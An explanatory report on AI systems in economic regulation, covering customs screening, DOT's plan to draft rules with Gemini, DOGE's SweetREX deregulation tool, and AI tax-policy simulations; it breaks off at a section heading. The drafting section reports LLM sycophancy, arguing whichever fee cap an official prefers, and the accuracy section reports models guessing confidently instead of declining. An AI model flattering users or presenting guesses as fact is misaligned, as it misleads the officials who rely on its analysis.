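# Delegating Economic Rule-Making, Drafting and Enforcement to AI Systems

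## What does it mean to delegate economic regulation to AI?

Economic regulation consists of binding public rules on trade, markets, finance, prices, products and taxes, and the monitoring and penalties used to enforce them. Regulators have long used computers for this work. In the late 1980s the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees securities markets, worked with the exchanges to replace the paper questionnaires they sent to brokers with an electronic system, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). AI extends automation to tasks that used to need an official's judgement, such as wording a rule or distinguishing a manipulative trade from one that is only unusual.

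An AI regulator is any AI system that a public authority uses to write, monitor or apply rules, however independent it is. An authority delegates a regulatory task when it lets an AI system do the task and people do not fully redo or check the output. This can happen even if the system has no formal power to decide. For example, the authority has delegated the decision if an official signs every proposal the system produces without reading it.

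A large language model (LLM) is an AI model trained on huge amounts of text to produce and analyse language. It can draft a clause or sort ten thousand letters from the public. An AI agent pursues a goal through many steps and acts on the world, for example by buying, selling or filing documents. Agents may end up acting for both regulated parties and regulators. Nikhil Rathi (2026), chief executive of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), predicted in his speech *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* that financial systems would "coordinate and transact" for their users. Some researchers already propose AI regulators for an economy in which agents trade with one another. Much regulatory automation still uses older software that follows fixed instructions or scores cases statistically, without LLMs or agents.

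### Four tasks

Regulation consists of choosing and drafting a rule, monitoring conduct, applying the rule to a case, and revising it. A small EU customs duty involves all of these tasks. Since 1 July 2026, the EU has charged €3 on goods worth up to €150 that arrive in parcels from outside the EU, most of them bought online.

Choosing the rule meant deciding to charge duty on such goods, which had been exempt. The Council of the EU's *EU action on the influx of small parcels* gives the reasons: sellers abroad were undercutting European businesses, dangerous products were entering the EU, and sellers were splitting shipments into many small parcels, which harmed the environment. Someone then had to settle the wording. The duty applies per tariff classification, the customs category of the goods. The European Commission's *Ensuring fairness and safety* (2026) gives examples. A buyer pays €3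 in duty on five T-shirts, because they share a classification, but €6 on three T-shirts and a watch. If the duty applied per parcel, adding the watch would not have increased it.

In the United States, agencies usually draft rules through notice and comment. The agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and must answer the significant ones. It can also ask the public open questions before it proposes anything. In a concept release of April 2026, the SEC asked what should become of its main market database, gave the public until 22 June to reply and promised to post every comment unchanged. This work involves reading and writing large amounts of text, so it is an obvious place to try an LLM.

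Monitoring means finding out what is in the parcels. The seller or importer declares the goods, and the Commission says many parcels are undervalued or falsely declared to avoid duty. Customs officers therefore compare declarations, look for odd patterns and open some parcels.

Applying the rule means making decisions about individual parcels. Suppose a parcel contains a watch and a fitness band that also tells the time. The buyer owes €3 if the band counts as a watch and €6 if it counts as another kind of device. Applying the rule also includes deciding on a penalty for a false declaration.

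The flat €3 duty is temporary. Ordinary duties will replace it once a shared EU customs data hub is running, which the EU expects in 2028, according to EU Transition Pathways' *Customs*. Other rules go longer without review. US banking agencies review theirs over a ten-year cycle, according to *Bank Regulatory Burden* by the GAO, the congressional audit office.

These tasks require different kinds of judgment. A tariff expert could decide whether the fitness band is a watch and defend the answer from the text. Deciding how much more expensive a cheap shirt may become to help European shops requires weighing one group's interests against another's, which the text can't settle. Mistakes also differ in how widely they apply. An officer who misclassifies one band overcharges one buyer, while a drafting error, or a misclassification built into software, affects every parcel of that kind.

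### Five degrees of delegation

For each task an authority can give an AI system more or less of the work. The customs duty again supplies the examples.

| Degree | What people still do | Customs example |
|---|---|---|
| AI assists | Form their own view and decide | The system lists earlier classifications of similar goods |
| AI recommends | Weigh the proposal with other evidence, then decide | The system suggests which parcels to open |
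| AI decides after a person approves | Approve or block a finished decision before it takes effect | The system prepares a €6 charge and an officer confirms it |
| AI decides subject to appeal | Step in only when someone objects | The system charges €6 at once and the importer may contest it |
| AI also changes the rule | Set limits beforehand and reverse changes afterwards | The system raises the duty when it detects that sellers are splitting shipments |

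In a "human in the loop" arrangement, a person must approve a decision before it takes effect. Formally, this is close to having the software only make recommendations. In practice, how much authority the software has depends on the reviewer's workload and on automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. An officer who receives ten proposals a day can think about each one. If that number rises to two thousand, the officer no longer can, and the software gains a greater degree of authority even though its code is unchanged.

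When charges no longer need an official's approval and can only be appealed, the job of finding errors shifts from the official to the person who pays, and hardly anyone will contest a wrong charge of €3.

The highest degree of delegation, letting AI change the rule, begins only when the system itself chooses the new rate, threshold or definition. Many taxes and tariffs already adjust by a formula that the legislature chose, so a computer that recalculates the rate is only applying the law.

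A regulatory system can delegate some tasks to AI more fully than others. A customs authority might let software impose the €3 charge subject to appeal, have it recommend parcels for inspection, use an LLM to help with drafting, and keep AI out of revision altogether. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US agency that polices lenders and credit bureaus, already divides its complaint handling between software and staff, though this is an example of automation in general rather than AI. *CFPB Workforce Restructuring Plan* (Gradler, 2026), a memorandum from the bureau's deputy director, describes the core of the complaint system as "largely automated". Software routes each complaint to the company concerned and returns the answer, and staff take over when the answer is late or defective. To explain why the bureau could not hand more of the routing to contractors, Gradler classed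 it as inherently governmental work that federal employees must perform, but evidently did not see this as a barrier to automating it.

The FCA is trying AI at the monitoring stage. Rathi described agentic AI as a possible "first responder" in the surveillance of wholesale markets, alongside supervisors' judgement. That would put it at about the level of recommendation. The US Transportation Department has started at the drafting stage, with a plan to use AI to draft regulations.

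### Volume against staff

The usual argument for delegation is that regulators have far too few people to monitor everything they oversee. The figures support this, though the reasons for the shortage vary.

Securities trading produces the largest volume of records. The Consolidated Audit Trail is a single record of activity across the US stock and options markets, which the SEC ordered in 2012 so that investigators could follow an order from one trading venue to another. Its designers planned for more than 58 billion records a day. It took in an average of 792 billion events a day in the third quarter of 2025, after a peak of 1.45 trillion on 7 April, according to a fee filing in the Federal Register, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc.; Notice of Filing* (2026). The operators' budget assumes growth of 35 per cent a year, which would double the load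 in under two and a half years.

Regulators never meant for people to read all these records. Someone who looked at one event a second for eight hours would get through 28,800, so reading one day's record would take about 27 million people. Software does the first pass, and people investigate what it flags. The human stage has not grown with the data. *Key Statistics*, published by FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, covers five years in which the events FINRA processed rose from 315 billion to 716 billion a day, while its referrals of suspected market abuse to the SEC and other authorities fell from 1,781 to 1,369 a year. Much of the growth is in quotes, and more quotes need not mean more abuse. SEC staff put the median number of options quotes at 8.8 billion a day in January 2017 and 243.8 billion in March 2025. These figures don't show that missed abuse has grown in proportion to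 the data, or how much abuse the software misses.

The gap is easier to picture at the EU's borders. The European Commission's *Goods bought online* puts the number of low-value items that entered in 2025 at close to 5.9 billion, compared with 1.4 billion in 2022 according to the European Parliament's *EU targets low-value imports via e-commerce platforms*. These items make up about 97 per cent of imported parcels but 2.1 per cent of import value, at an average price below €9. Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU customs* cites Commission figures showing that customs officers carried out 387,588 product checks in 2025, or one for every 15,385 items, compared with one for every 4,926 in 2022. These rates imply roughly 300,000 checks in 2022, so the number of checks rose, but much more slowly than the number of items.

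These checks test whether products are safe and lawful, not whether the duty is right, but they involve the same officers and parcels. Customs suspended the release of goods in more than half of the 2025 checks and issued a final refusal in 15 per cent. Because officers choose what to open, those rates can't be projected onto the other six billion items, but they do suggest that there are many more violations than officers have time to find. The European Commission's *Large-scale EU customs control action* (2026) concedes that customs cannot adequately control small consignments "with traditional methods", and a €3 duty will not pay for much of an officer's time.

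Consumer finance is a less clear case. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) counts 352,400 complaints in 2019, 3,187,900 in 2024 and 6,635,400 in 2025. Gradler's memorandum lists 116 people in the office that handles them, or about 57,000 of the 2025 complaints each. Automation makes that workload manageable, and the bureau sent 97 per cent of the complaints it forwarded within a day. But complaints that need a person to route them build up. The bureau's inspector general, the Federal Reserve OIG, found in *Impacts of Certain CFPB Workforce and Contract Actions on Agency Operations* (2026) that about 17,100 were waiting in June 2026, 3,800 of them for more than a month.

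Some of the complaints may not be genuine. The CFPB blames credit-repair firms and others for misusing the process, and companies sent back about 469,800 complaints as suspected fraud. But one credit bureau, which was judging complaints against itself, sent back more than nine-tenths of those.

In bank supervision, governments have widened the gap by cutting staff. The CFPB's supervision division had 350 people in March 2026, against 523 authorised posts. Its leadership wants to keep 77, but a court order was still blocking that plan in July. The division completed 200 examinations in 2024 and has scheduled 64 for 2026. The Federal Reserve plans to shrink its supervision division from an authorised 500 to about 350, the ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation planned to shed nearly 330 examiners, according to Bloomberg Law's *FDIC Workforce Cuts Won't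 Detract From Agency Mission, Hill Says* (2025). Its acting chairman said that the core work would not suffer, but its inspector general warned of strain on supervision, according to American Banker's *FDIC staff reductions raise watchdog concerns*. These shortages are policy choices that governments could reverse by hiring.

In Britain, the regulatory workload is growing sharply. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which already regulates 35,500 firms, is about to take on anti-money-laundering supervision of some 60,000 more businesses, according to PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026).

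### Volume, speed and complexity

Arguments for AI regulators often combine several difficulties. The SEC likewise explains the need for its audit trail by citing trading "at high speeds and volumes and across trading venues". Considering these difficulties separately helps because AI is a better answer to some than to others.

Volume is a problem when there are too many cases to check, even if an official could settle each one easily. Most parcels are like this. Automated screening helps, and more officers would too, but an authority can also change the rule so that there is less to check. The EU has partly done this with a flat €3 duty. Customs doesn't have to value a €9 shirt exactly, but someone must still confirm that the parcel is worth less than €150.

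Speed is a problem when events move faster than regulators can respond. If a manipulative scheme is over in seconds, a hundred extra analysts could detect it sooner afterwards but not stop it. Regulators must then either intervene automatically, with human review afterwards, or slow the market down. Rule-making can also be too slow. Rathi told the industry that legislation "will never keep up" with technology, and cited Buy Now Pay Later credit, which took about six years to come within the FCA's remit. Drafting can hardly have taken much of that time, so an LLM that drafts in minutes would have saved little of it. The FCA instead intervened before the law changed, and Rathi expects it to use its existing market-wide powers more often.

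Complexity remains a problem even when there is only one case and plenty of time. Before the audit trail existed, SEC investigators who wanted to follow trading across venues had to merge records in different formats, often with no common field to link them, which led to errors. A shared format fixed this without AI. In other cases the facts or the law are themselves complex, as with the fitness band or with complaints that reach the CFPB with half the details missing. A capable AI system might handle such cases when an overworked official cannot. But delegation is also hardest to check here, because an official who could not work out the case alone will struggle to tell whether the system is right.

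## Can AI draft regulations?

In a few minutes, an LLM can write a document that looks like a regulation, but under US law an agency also needs a statute that permits the rule, wording that works in cases its drafters didn't foresee, reasons for its choices, and answers to significant objections. How much of this work AI can take over varies by step and depends largely on how easily an official can spot the model's mistakes.

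### How a US agency makes a rule

Suppose an agency wants to cap the fee that banks charge for late credit card payments. Its lawyers start with the statute, which requires such fees to be "reasonable and proportional", then look up how courts have read those words and which existing rules a cap would affect. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026) describes what LLMs can and can't do well in such work. Jordan Ascher, a lawyer without technical training, is policy counsel at Governing for Impact, a regulatory policy group. In his account, LLMs explain legal ideas well when people have written a lot about them. They may do badly when a question depends on particular facts they haven't been given, and they tend to sound confident either way. In legal research, an LLM may invent a case, which a lawyer can catch by looking it up. It may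 also omit a real one, which is much harder to notice.

Policy staff then work out who pays late fees and what banks would do if the fees fell. An LLM can summarise the research, set out competing views and criticise the agency's proposal. The danger is sycophancy, the tendency of LLMs to tell users what they want to hear. An official who asks for the case for a $10 cap will get one, and so will a colleague who prefers $30. Instructions that call for candour help to some extent. Ascher reports that, with such instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, generally declines to make plainly wrong legal arguments. But neither cap is plainly wrong, so candour alone wouldn't settle which to choose.

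The draft has two parts. The regulatory text, which may be short, goes into the Code of Federal Regulations and binds the banks. The preamble, often far longer, sets out the agency's legal authority, evidence and reasoning. LLMs write both fluently. An error in the regulatory text does more direct damage. If the definition of "late" ignores payments that arrive on a Sunday, every bank in the country may charge a late fee for them. A weak preamble causes trouble later, when someone asks why the agency chose $10. Delegating the drafting can also weaken the agency's own thinking. Ascher quotes Bridget Dooling, who studies administrative law at Ohio State University, as saying, "If you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking."

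The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House, reviews important drafts before agencies publish them. The public then comments on the published draft. An LLM can group the comments by argument, summarise them and draft replies, but it fails badly if it drops a serious objection that only one or two people raised. The agency then revises the text, answers the comments in a new preamble and publishes the final rule. An LLM can redraft the text quickly, but after a change to one clause, the preamble may still justify the earlier version of the rule.

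### The Transportation Department's plan

In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to write rules with its own version of Gemini, Google's LLM. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, told colleagues that getting a draft out of Gemini shouldn't take more than 20 minutes. He wanted rules to go from idea to a draft ready for OIRA review in 30 days, a process that can take months or years for complex rules.

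More than 100 employees had watched a demonstration in December 2025. Attendees recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work of writing regulations. He asked the audience for a topic and typed in some keywords, and Gemini produced something that resembled a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document that opens a proposed rule to public comment. One staff member recalled that it lacked the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations. For the late-fee rule, this would mean pages of argument for a cap without the provision that sets it.

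The demonstration was a poor test of Gemini. The presenter gave it no statute, data or policy decision to work from, and he could presumably have asked for the missing text. But one might have expected a department about to rely on the tool to show it working on a real rule.

The officials' case was mainly about speed. Zerzan said the department did not need perfect rules or even very good ones: "We want good enough." He added, "We're flooding the zone." Putting speed first can be sensible, since an adequate safety rule this year may save more lives than an excellent one in five years. The department also has fewer people to do the work. It has lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, since President Trump returned to office. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America thought those losses weakened the case for AI drafting, because the people who left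 were the ones who could have caught the model's mistakes.

The presenter's reported remark that most of a preamble is "word salad" is harder to defend. Preambles contain a lot of boilerplate, but they also contain the agency's reasons, and an official who regards those reasons as filler is unlikely to check them closely.

Staff objected that rule-writing takes knowledge of the subject, the statutes and the case law, and that DOT's rules keep aircraft in the air and gas pipelines from exploding. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high school intern write the rules. He warned that "going fast and breaking things means people are going to get hurt". These were predictions, and nobody in ProPublica's account pointed to a harmful rule that AI had written. Zerzan called DOT the "point of the spear" of federal AI use, but one senior technology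 official in the administration thought this was "very much a marketing thing".

Ascher went further than the staff, arguing in Tech Policy Press' *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* that LLMs were "set to do the deciding" and that people would merely monitor "AI-to-AI interactions". That overstates what ProPublica found. The second phrase came from a cybersecurity official on a panel, who was predicting where the department's adoption of AI would eventually lead. At the demonstration, the presenter expected staff to correct the drafts. Still, one employee understood the future job as proofreading the machine's output, and if staff have no time to reconsider the substance of a rule, they have in effect delegated it.

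A DOT staff member told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule, which had not yet been published. ProPublica did not name the rule, so outsiders can hardly follow what became of it. The use on record by August 2026 was more modest. The department's AI plans describe agents that categorise public comments and detect their sentiment, according to *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026). Those plans don't show that DOT has stopped drafting with Gemini.

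### DOGE's tool for repealing rules

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team associated with Elon Musk, wanted AI to choose which rules to repeal and write the repeals. *The Washington Post* obtained its plan in July 2025, and The Jackpot's *DOGE builds AI tool to cut 50 percent of federal regulations* reproduces part of the Post's report. The tool would analyse about 200,000 federal regulations, and DOGE expected to cut about 100,000 of them. The deadline was 20 January 2026, the first anniversary of Trump's inauguration, according to TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*. E&E News' *Trump team eyes deep reg cuts with help from AI* quoted a White House spokesperson as saying at the time that the administration was exploring "all options".

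The best account of how the tool works comes from DOGE's slides and instructions, which the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) had to release under freedom of information law as *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026). The tool's name refers to the DOGE associate Christopher Sweet. *FAR from the APA*, by James Goodwin and Arvind Salem on the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, Notice & Comment, adds that Sweet was a third-year economics undergraduate and that the tool ran mainly on Gemini.

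SweetREX checks each section of a regulation against the statutes that authorise it and marks whether the section is required by statute. It also highlights clauses to remove from sections that stay. Policy staff review the results in a spreadsheet with one row per section, and agree, disagree or exclude the section from the exercise. The tool then uses the completed spreadsheet to draft a marked-up regulation and two alternative documents, an ordinary proposed rule and a direct final rule. A direct final rule is a faster route for changes that the agency expects nobody to contest. After the comment period, the tool groups the comments by argument, lawyers choose which arguments to reflect in the rule, and the tool emails a draft of the final rule within minutes.

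The instructions list nine grounds for deletion. Some are legal or textual, such as lacking a clear basis in the statute or only repeating it. A lawyer could check the model's answers on those by comparing two passages. Others are policy judgements, such as whether costs to private parties appear to outweigh public benefits or whether a rule unjustifiably impedes innovation. The slide on the model's inputs lists only statutes. Statutes don't show what a rule costs a lender or saves a tenant, so the model had to rely on whatever its training data contained for those judgements.

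It is also odd to ask whether a statute requires a regulation, because Congress often permits an agency to make rules without requiring any particular one, as with the late-fee cap. A tool could correctly find that no statute requires a $10 cap, but that would not be a reason to repeal the cap.

DOGE's instructions told HUD staff that they were in control of every decision, but also made deletion "the default case". A reviewer had to write about three or four sentences to justify keeping a section that the tool had marked for deletion, but only about one to delete a section it had marked to keep. Rescuing 300 sections would take roughly a thousand sentences, while accepting their deletion meant selecting "agree" 300 times. The form therefore encouraged automation bias, which is usually an unintended result of workload. Goodwin and Salem conclude that the AI's recommendations were "treated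 as presumptively correct", which seems right.

The promised savings depended on people spending little time checking the tool's work. DOGE estimated that lawyers would spend 30 hours per section by hand and 1.2 hours with the tool. If each of the 100,000 rules were a single section, that would reduce the job from about 1,500 lawyers working for a year to about 60. In its slides, DOGE also estimated that analysing and answering more than 100,000 comments would take ten hours per section by hand and 12 minutes with AI. Even for a rule with ten sections, the manual estimate leaves under four seconds per comment. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled 'regulation extermination' tool to HUD* quotes a former Labor Department official who called the baseline for comment review "wildly incorrect", since the work often took weeks even on rules the department wanted out quickly. The 12 minutes estimated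 for AI is enough time to read a summary of the comments but not to check whether it is accurate.

DOGE said the tool completed "decisions on 1,083 regulatory sections" at HUD in under two weeks, or more than 100 every working day. It also said the tool wrote "100% of deregulations" at the CFPB, the consumer finance regulator. One HUD employee reported several errors, including places where the tool misread the statute and wrongly described the drafters of existing rules as having misunderstood the law. One employee's account can't establish an error rate, but it does show how such mistakes might get through, because the tool's users were looking for confident statements that a rule's authors had misread the law.

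The deadline passed in January 2026. FedScoop reported in May that it was still unclear whether HUD had written or rescinded any rule on the tool's advice. HUD's inventory of AI uses did not list the tool, and the department did not answer questions about whether it had deployed it. According to the Freedom of the Press Foundation, HUD also withheld more than 100 documents about how the DOGE team used AI to pick regulations, invoking an exemption meant for candid discussion among staff. Democracy Forward, the legal group that obtained the slides, has sued HUD and three other agencies for records on AI and deregulation. The missing records matter because much of the policy would have been in the prompts, the instructions that tell the model what to look for. DOGE boasted of more than 8,000 words of them.

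### Treasury, Virginia and the United Arab Emirates

The Treasury Department has reported a tool with the same two functions as DOGE's. Ascher says only that it can identify regulations for rescission and draft regulatory documents. FedScoop's *IRS ramps up AI use amid staff cuts, Treasury inventory shows* reports 129 AI uses in the department's latest inventory, up from 54 a year earlier. The department's *Treasury Compliance Plan* promises mandatory training, user agreements and "structured oversight" of generative AI. These general safeguards don't show how many of the tool's proposals Treasury's lawyers have rejected or whether any has become a rule, which would be more informative about the tool.

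Other governments have announced similar projects. In July 2025 Virginia's then governor, Glenn Youngkin, issued Executive Order 51, which put AI agents to work scanning the state's regulations and guidance for conflicts with statute, duplication and wordy language. Officials can easily check much of this work by putting the conflicting passages side by side. The United Arab Emirates has a more ambitious plan. Its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office in April 2025, and the *Financial Times* reported that AI would draw on a database of laws, court judgments and public services to regularly suggest amendments. The government expected lawmaking to become 70 per cent faster. Like DOGE's figure, this forecast concerns speed and not the quality of the resulting law.

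### Accuracy

LLMs produce false statements partly because they guess when they should decline to answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI systems, measures how often a model guessed instead of declining on the factual questions it failed to answer correctly. Some leading models have guessed on more than half of those questions, while others guess far less often.

This rate measures how often a model guesses when it lacks the answer, so a model that can answer nearly every question correctly could have a high rate and still make few errors. For an agency, a guess is the worst kind of mistake because nothing in the text marks it as a guess. At an event covered by Government Executive (2025), one speaker called it "deeply problematic" that users rely on answers because they seem confident. The rate varies between models, which undercuts the common complaint that no LLM can be trusted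 with facts. An agency that picks a model that usually declines to answer rather than guess, and gives it the statute to work from, should see far fewer fabrications than one that types keywords into whatever model is available.

Some agencies, including DOT, already use AI to sort public comments. Lee reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention also has a tool that marks each comment as supporting, opposing or neutral. Skerry (2026) reports in *Don't Believe the Hype*, a memo for the campaign group Public Citizen, that the advocacy group Student Defense has sued to find out whether the Education Department used AI to review and answer comments, as the group alleges.

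When reviewing public comments, LLMs are probably best at sorting them by sentiment, which is probably also the least important part of the job. Agencies have to answer significant points, however many people raise them. One engineer who shows that a proposed brake standard would fail in cold weather deserves a fuller answer than ten thousand copies of a form letter.

This makes accuracy hard to measure. In a docket of 20,000 comments, 40 might raise a point that the agency must answer. Software that missed all 40 and labelled everything else correctly would be 99.8 per cent accurate. An official who then read 500 comments chosen at random would have a more than one-in-three chance of seeing none of the 40, and so of not discovering the error.

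Ascher suggests two better checks. An agency could run an LLM on the comments from past rules and compare the results with its own analysis from the time. It could also pick out new comments that its staff consider significant and see whether the LLM's summary covers them. He describes these as tests that agencies might develop, which suggests that the accuracy of LLM comment review was largely unproven as of April 2026. The check on past rules could overstate a model's accuracy on new ones, because agencies publish their responses to comments and the model may have been trained on them.

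### Ascher's verification test

Ascher proposes that agencies use an LLM for a task only if checking its output takes much less effort than doing the analysis themselves.

Suppose a task takes W hours by hand, checking an LLM's version takes V hours, and a share p of those versions are so bad that someone must redo the task by hand. The average time with the LLM is then V + pW, so the agency saves time only if V is less than (1 − p)W.

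Ascher's easy example is whether a rule is consistent with the holding of one court case. The LLM names the case, quotes the passage and explains how the rule fits it. A lawyer reads the passage and judges the explanation, and so sees everything the answer depends on. If the analysis takes six hours by hand and one hour to check, and one output in ten needs redoing by hand, the average time falls to 1.6 hours.

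His hard example is whether the rule is consistent with *all* relevant precedent. The LLM might discuss thirty cases correctly but miss a thirty-first that invalidates the rule. The lawyer can't find that omission by reading the thirty and has to search the case law again, which was most of the original job. If the work takes 60 hours by hand and 55 to check, then with the same failure rate, using the LLM increases the total slightly, to 61 hours.

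Skerry applies the same reasoning to the whole record behind a rule. Officials would have to verify each item the AI relied on and then look for what it had left out, which she expects to take longer than having experts build the record themselves. Her prediction is more convincing for omissions than for cited items, since looking up a study is quick. Public Citizen wants AI kept out of rulemaking altogether. The verification test doesn't support a ban that broad, because much of rule-writing resembles the easy example, such as finding conflicts between two texts, simplifying a paragraph, or listing objections to a proposal before the public does. If an LLM produces twelve objections and only three are any good, staff can quickly discard the other nine.

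Ascher thinks the test rules out DOGE's and DOT's ambitions. He argues that an agency should generate only as much text as its staff can properly review. On that view, a draft produced in 20 minutes is harmless if experts then spend two months on it, but DOT's timetable allows 30 days for everything up to OIRA review.

### What better models would change

A better model makes fewer mistakes, which lowers p. In the hard example, though, a model that never erred would only bring the average down from 61 hours to 55. The lawyer wouldn't know that the model was right and would still have to check its work, so large savings come only when the agency checks less.

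An agency would sometimes be right to rely on an LLM's work even when the only way to verify it is to repeat it. Ascher's test, applied strictly, would rule this out, but it would also forbid a general counsel to rely on a junior lawyer's search of the precedents. Senior officials rely on such searches every day because they trust the lawyer's record and know that a bad mistake would hurt the lawyer's career. Ascher himself compares LLMs to junior staff, so he can hardly object in principle to building trust this way.

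An LLM has no career at stake when it makes a mistake, but an agency can establish its track record faster than any junior lawyer's. The agency could give it several hundred legal questions that experts had already answered, withhold the answers, and count the misses. If the model overlooked important cases less often than the agency's own lawyers did, repeating every search would be hard to justify. The results would apply only to one version of the model and one type of question, so the agency would have to repeat the test whenever the supplier replaced the model. They would also be least informative about new statutes and unusual rules, where agencies most need help.

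Better models can also make checking easier by linking each claim to the sentence that supports it. Ascher recommends asking the same question several times, because answers that vary reveal uncertainty. Consistent answers are weaker evidence that the model is right, since five runs of one model may all miss the same obscure case for the same reason. Running models from different companies would help somewhat, though they are trained on much of the same text.

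So the set of tasks that pass the test should grow as models improve, and some judgements from early 2026 already look too pessimistic. The former Labor Department official told FedScoop that it was "infeasible" for an LLM to form reasoned judgements about whether Congress had given an agency authority under *Loper Bright*, the 2024 Supreme Court decision that ended judges' deference to agencies on ambiguous statutes. But an LLM can set out the competing readings for a lawyer to assess. Cases where experts would disagree about the answer itself are harder. An agency can test whether a model found every relevant precedent, but it has no agreed answer to check against when the question is whether the late fee should be $10 or $30.

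## Can AI work out which economic rules are best?

An LLM can draft a late-fee cap of $10 as easily as one of $30. To choose between them, an agency needs a forecast of what banks and cardholders would do under each cap, and a view of whose gains and losses matter most. Some researchers make this kind of choice by building a simulated economy, having software try many rules in it, and keeping the rule with the highest score. Much of this work concerns income tax, where economists already have a formula for the best rates, so researchers can test whether the software's rates do better.

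### Searching for a policy by simulation

In these simulations, a learner called the planner sets the tax rates. Simulated workers then change how much they work until they can't do any better for themselves. The planner uses the result to adjust the rates, aiming to raise a stated measure of welfare, and the workers adapt again. Both sides usually use reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score.

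This is a two-level optimisation:

Outer level: choose τ to maximise W(τ, b₁, …, bₙ).

Inner level: for every worker i, choose bᵢ to maximise Uᵢ(τ, bᵢ, b₋ᵢ).

Here τ is the list of tax rates, one for each income bracket, and n is the number of workers. Worker i follows bᵢ, a rule for what to do in each situation, and b₋ᵢ stands for the rules everyone else follows. Uᵢ is worker i's expected utility, which rises with after-tax income and falls with work. W is society's expected welfare, as the researchers define it.

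The planner has to judge each tax schedule by its results after workers have adapted to it. A 90 per cent top rate might raise a lot of revenue if high earners kept working as before, but much less once they cut their hours. The planner and the workers also learn at the same time, which makes learning unstable because each has to adapt to the other's changing behaviour.

### The AI Economist

Researchers at the software company Salesforce built the best-known system of this kind, the AI Economist. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) describe a grid on which four or ten simulated workers gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coins. The workers differ in building skill. Nobody programmed their roles, but the skilled workers learned to buy materials and build, while the others learned to gather materials and sell them.

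Each run lasts ten tax years. At the start of each year, the planner sets a rate for each of seven fixed income brackets, such as 9 to 39 coins, and the simulation shares the revenue equally among the workers. To keep the learning stable, the researchers first exposed the workers to random taxes, so that they could cope with a wide range of rates before the planner began to optimise.

The planner tried to maximize either average utility, with extra weight on low earners, or equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins, and equality is a score that reaches 1 when everyone has the same amount. Under the second goal, an economy with 1,000 coins and an equality score of 0.5 gets 500. If a tax cuts output to 900 coins but raises equality to 0.6, the economy gets 540, so the planner would choose the tax.

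The main rival was a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001:

T′(z) = (1 − G(z)) / (1 − G(z) + a(z) × e)

T′(z) is the tax rate on the next dollar for someone who earns z. G(z) is the value society places on an extra dollar for people who earn more than z, relative to an extra dollar for the average person. a(z) is high when many people earn about z compared with the number who earn more, in which case taxing that next dollar discourages many people from earning it and collects from few. The elasticity, e, is the percentage by which people's income rises when they get to keep 1 per cent more of each extra dollar.

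In a simple economy where every worker makes one decision, as the Saez formula assumes, the planner set nearly the same tax rates as the formula. This was a useful check, because the formula gives the right answer in that setting. In the building economy with four workers, the planner scored 8 per cent higher than the formula on utility and 12 per cent higher on equality times productivity. With ten workers, the margins were 2 and 8.6 per cent.

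Saez's formula did worse because it treats workers as independent of one another. In the four-worker economy, only the best builder earned enough to pay the rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins. Raising that rate still reduced the incomes of the two least skilled workers, because the builder bought less wood and stone. A standard regression on the simulated data put the elasticity at about 0.87, but the formula gave the best results with a value of about 3. If G is 0.4 and a is 1.5, the formula gives a tax rate of 31 per cent with an elasticity of 0.87 and 12 per cent with an elasticity of 3. Zheng and colleagues used the better value in their comparison, so the planner's advantage didn't come from a poor choice of elasticity.

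The winning schedule was strange, with the highest rates on incomes from 39 to 160 coins and lower rates on either side. The researchers write that the economy is too complex for an intuitive explanation of such schedules. An agency that had to defend these rates in a preamble could say little except that they scored well.

In an earlier paper, also called *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) reported that their planner balanced equality and productivity 16 per cent better than Saez in simulation. When they applied a learned schedule to paid participants, the balance was only about as good as under Saez's rates, although the AI's schedule did better on the measure that favours low earners. That is respectable for rates that had never been adjusted to human behaviour. The 2021 paper describes its results as "not ready to be implemented as real-world policy".

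### LLMs as taxpayers and planners

More recent projects simulate workers with LLMs instead of with agents that care only about coins and effort. Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, gave each of 100 simulated workers a short biography and an earning power drawn from US census data. The workers chose their weekly hours, from 0 to 100. Another LLM acted as planner. It read summaries of incomes and welfare, and once per tax year it could move the rate in each of the seven US federal tax brackets by up to 20 percentage points.

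The planner's final schedule raised welfare by 93 per cent over actual US rates, while a Saez-style schedule raised it by 114 per cent. The abstract nevertheless describes the planner as an improvement on Saez. The researchers found the Saez-style schedule by searching around the planner's own answer, which gave that schedule an advantage in the comparison.

We can't learn much about real taxpayers from either percentage. One biography describes an entrepreneur for whom higher taxes "feel like a punishment for success". In these runs, an LLM judged whether each worker was satisfied with the tax system, and the researchers set the penalty for dissatisfaction so that rates one bracket out of line would halve a worker's utility. The planner could therefore gain a lot by removing dissatisfaction that the researchers had built into the simulation.

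*TaxAgent* (2025) reports a clearer win for an LLM planner, which beat three other tax systems, including Saez's. Simulations have also become much larger. *Position* (2026), a paper on predicting AI's effect on jobs, describes one that models whether 8.4 million New Yorkers take part in the labour force. Its makers checked it against census and labour statistics.

Karten and colleagues used a model with 8 billion parameters, far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. A current model would probably find better schedules in the same simulation, but the simulated workers would be no more like real people.

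### Would people respond as the simulation predicts?

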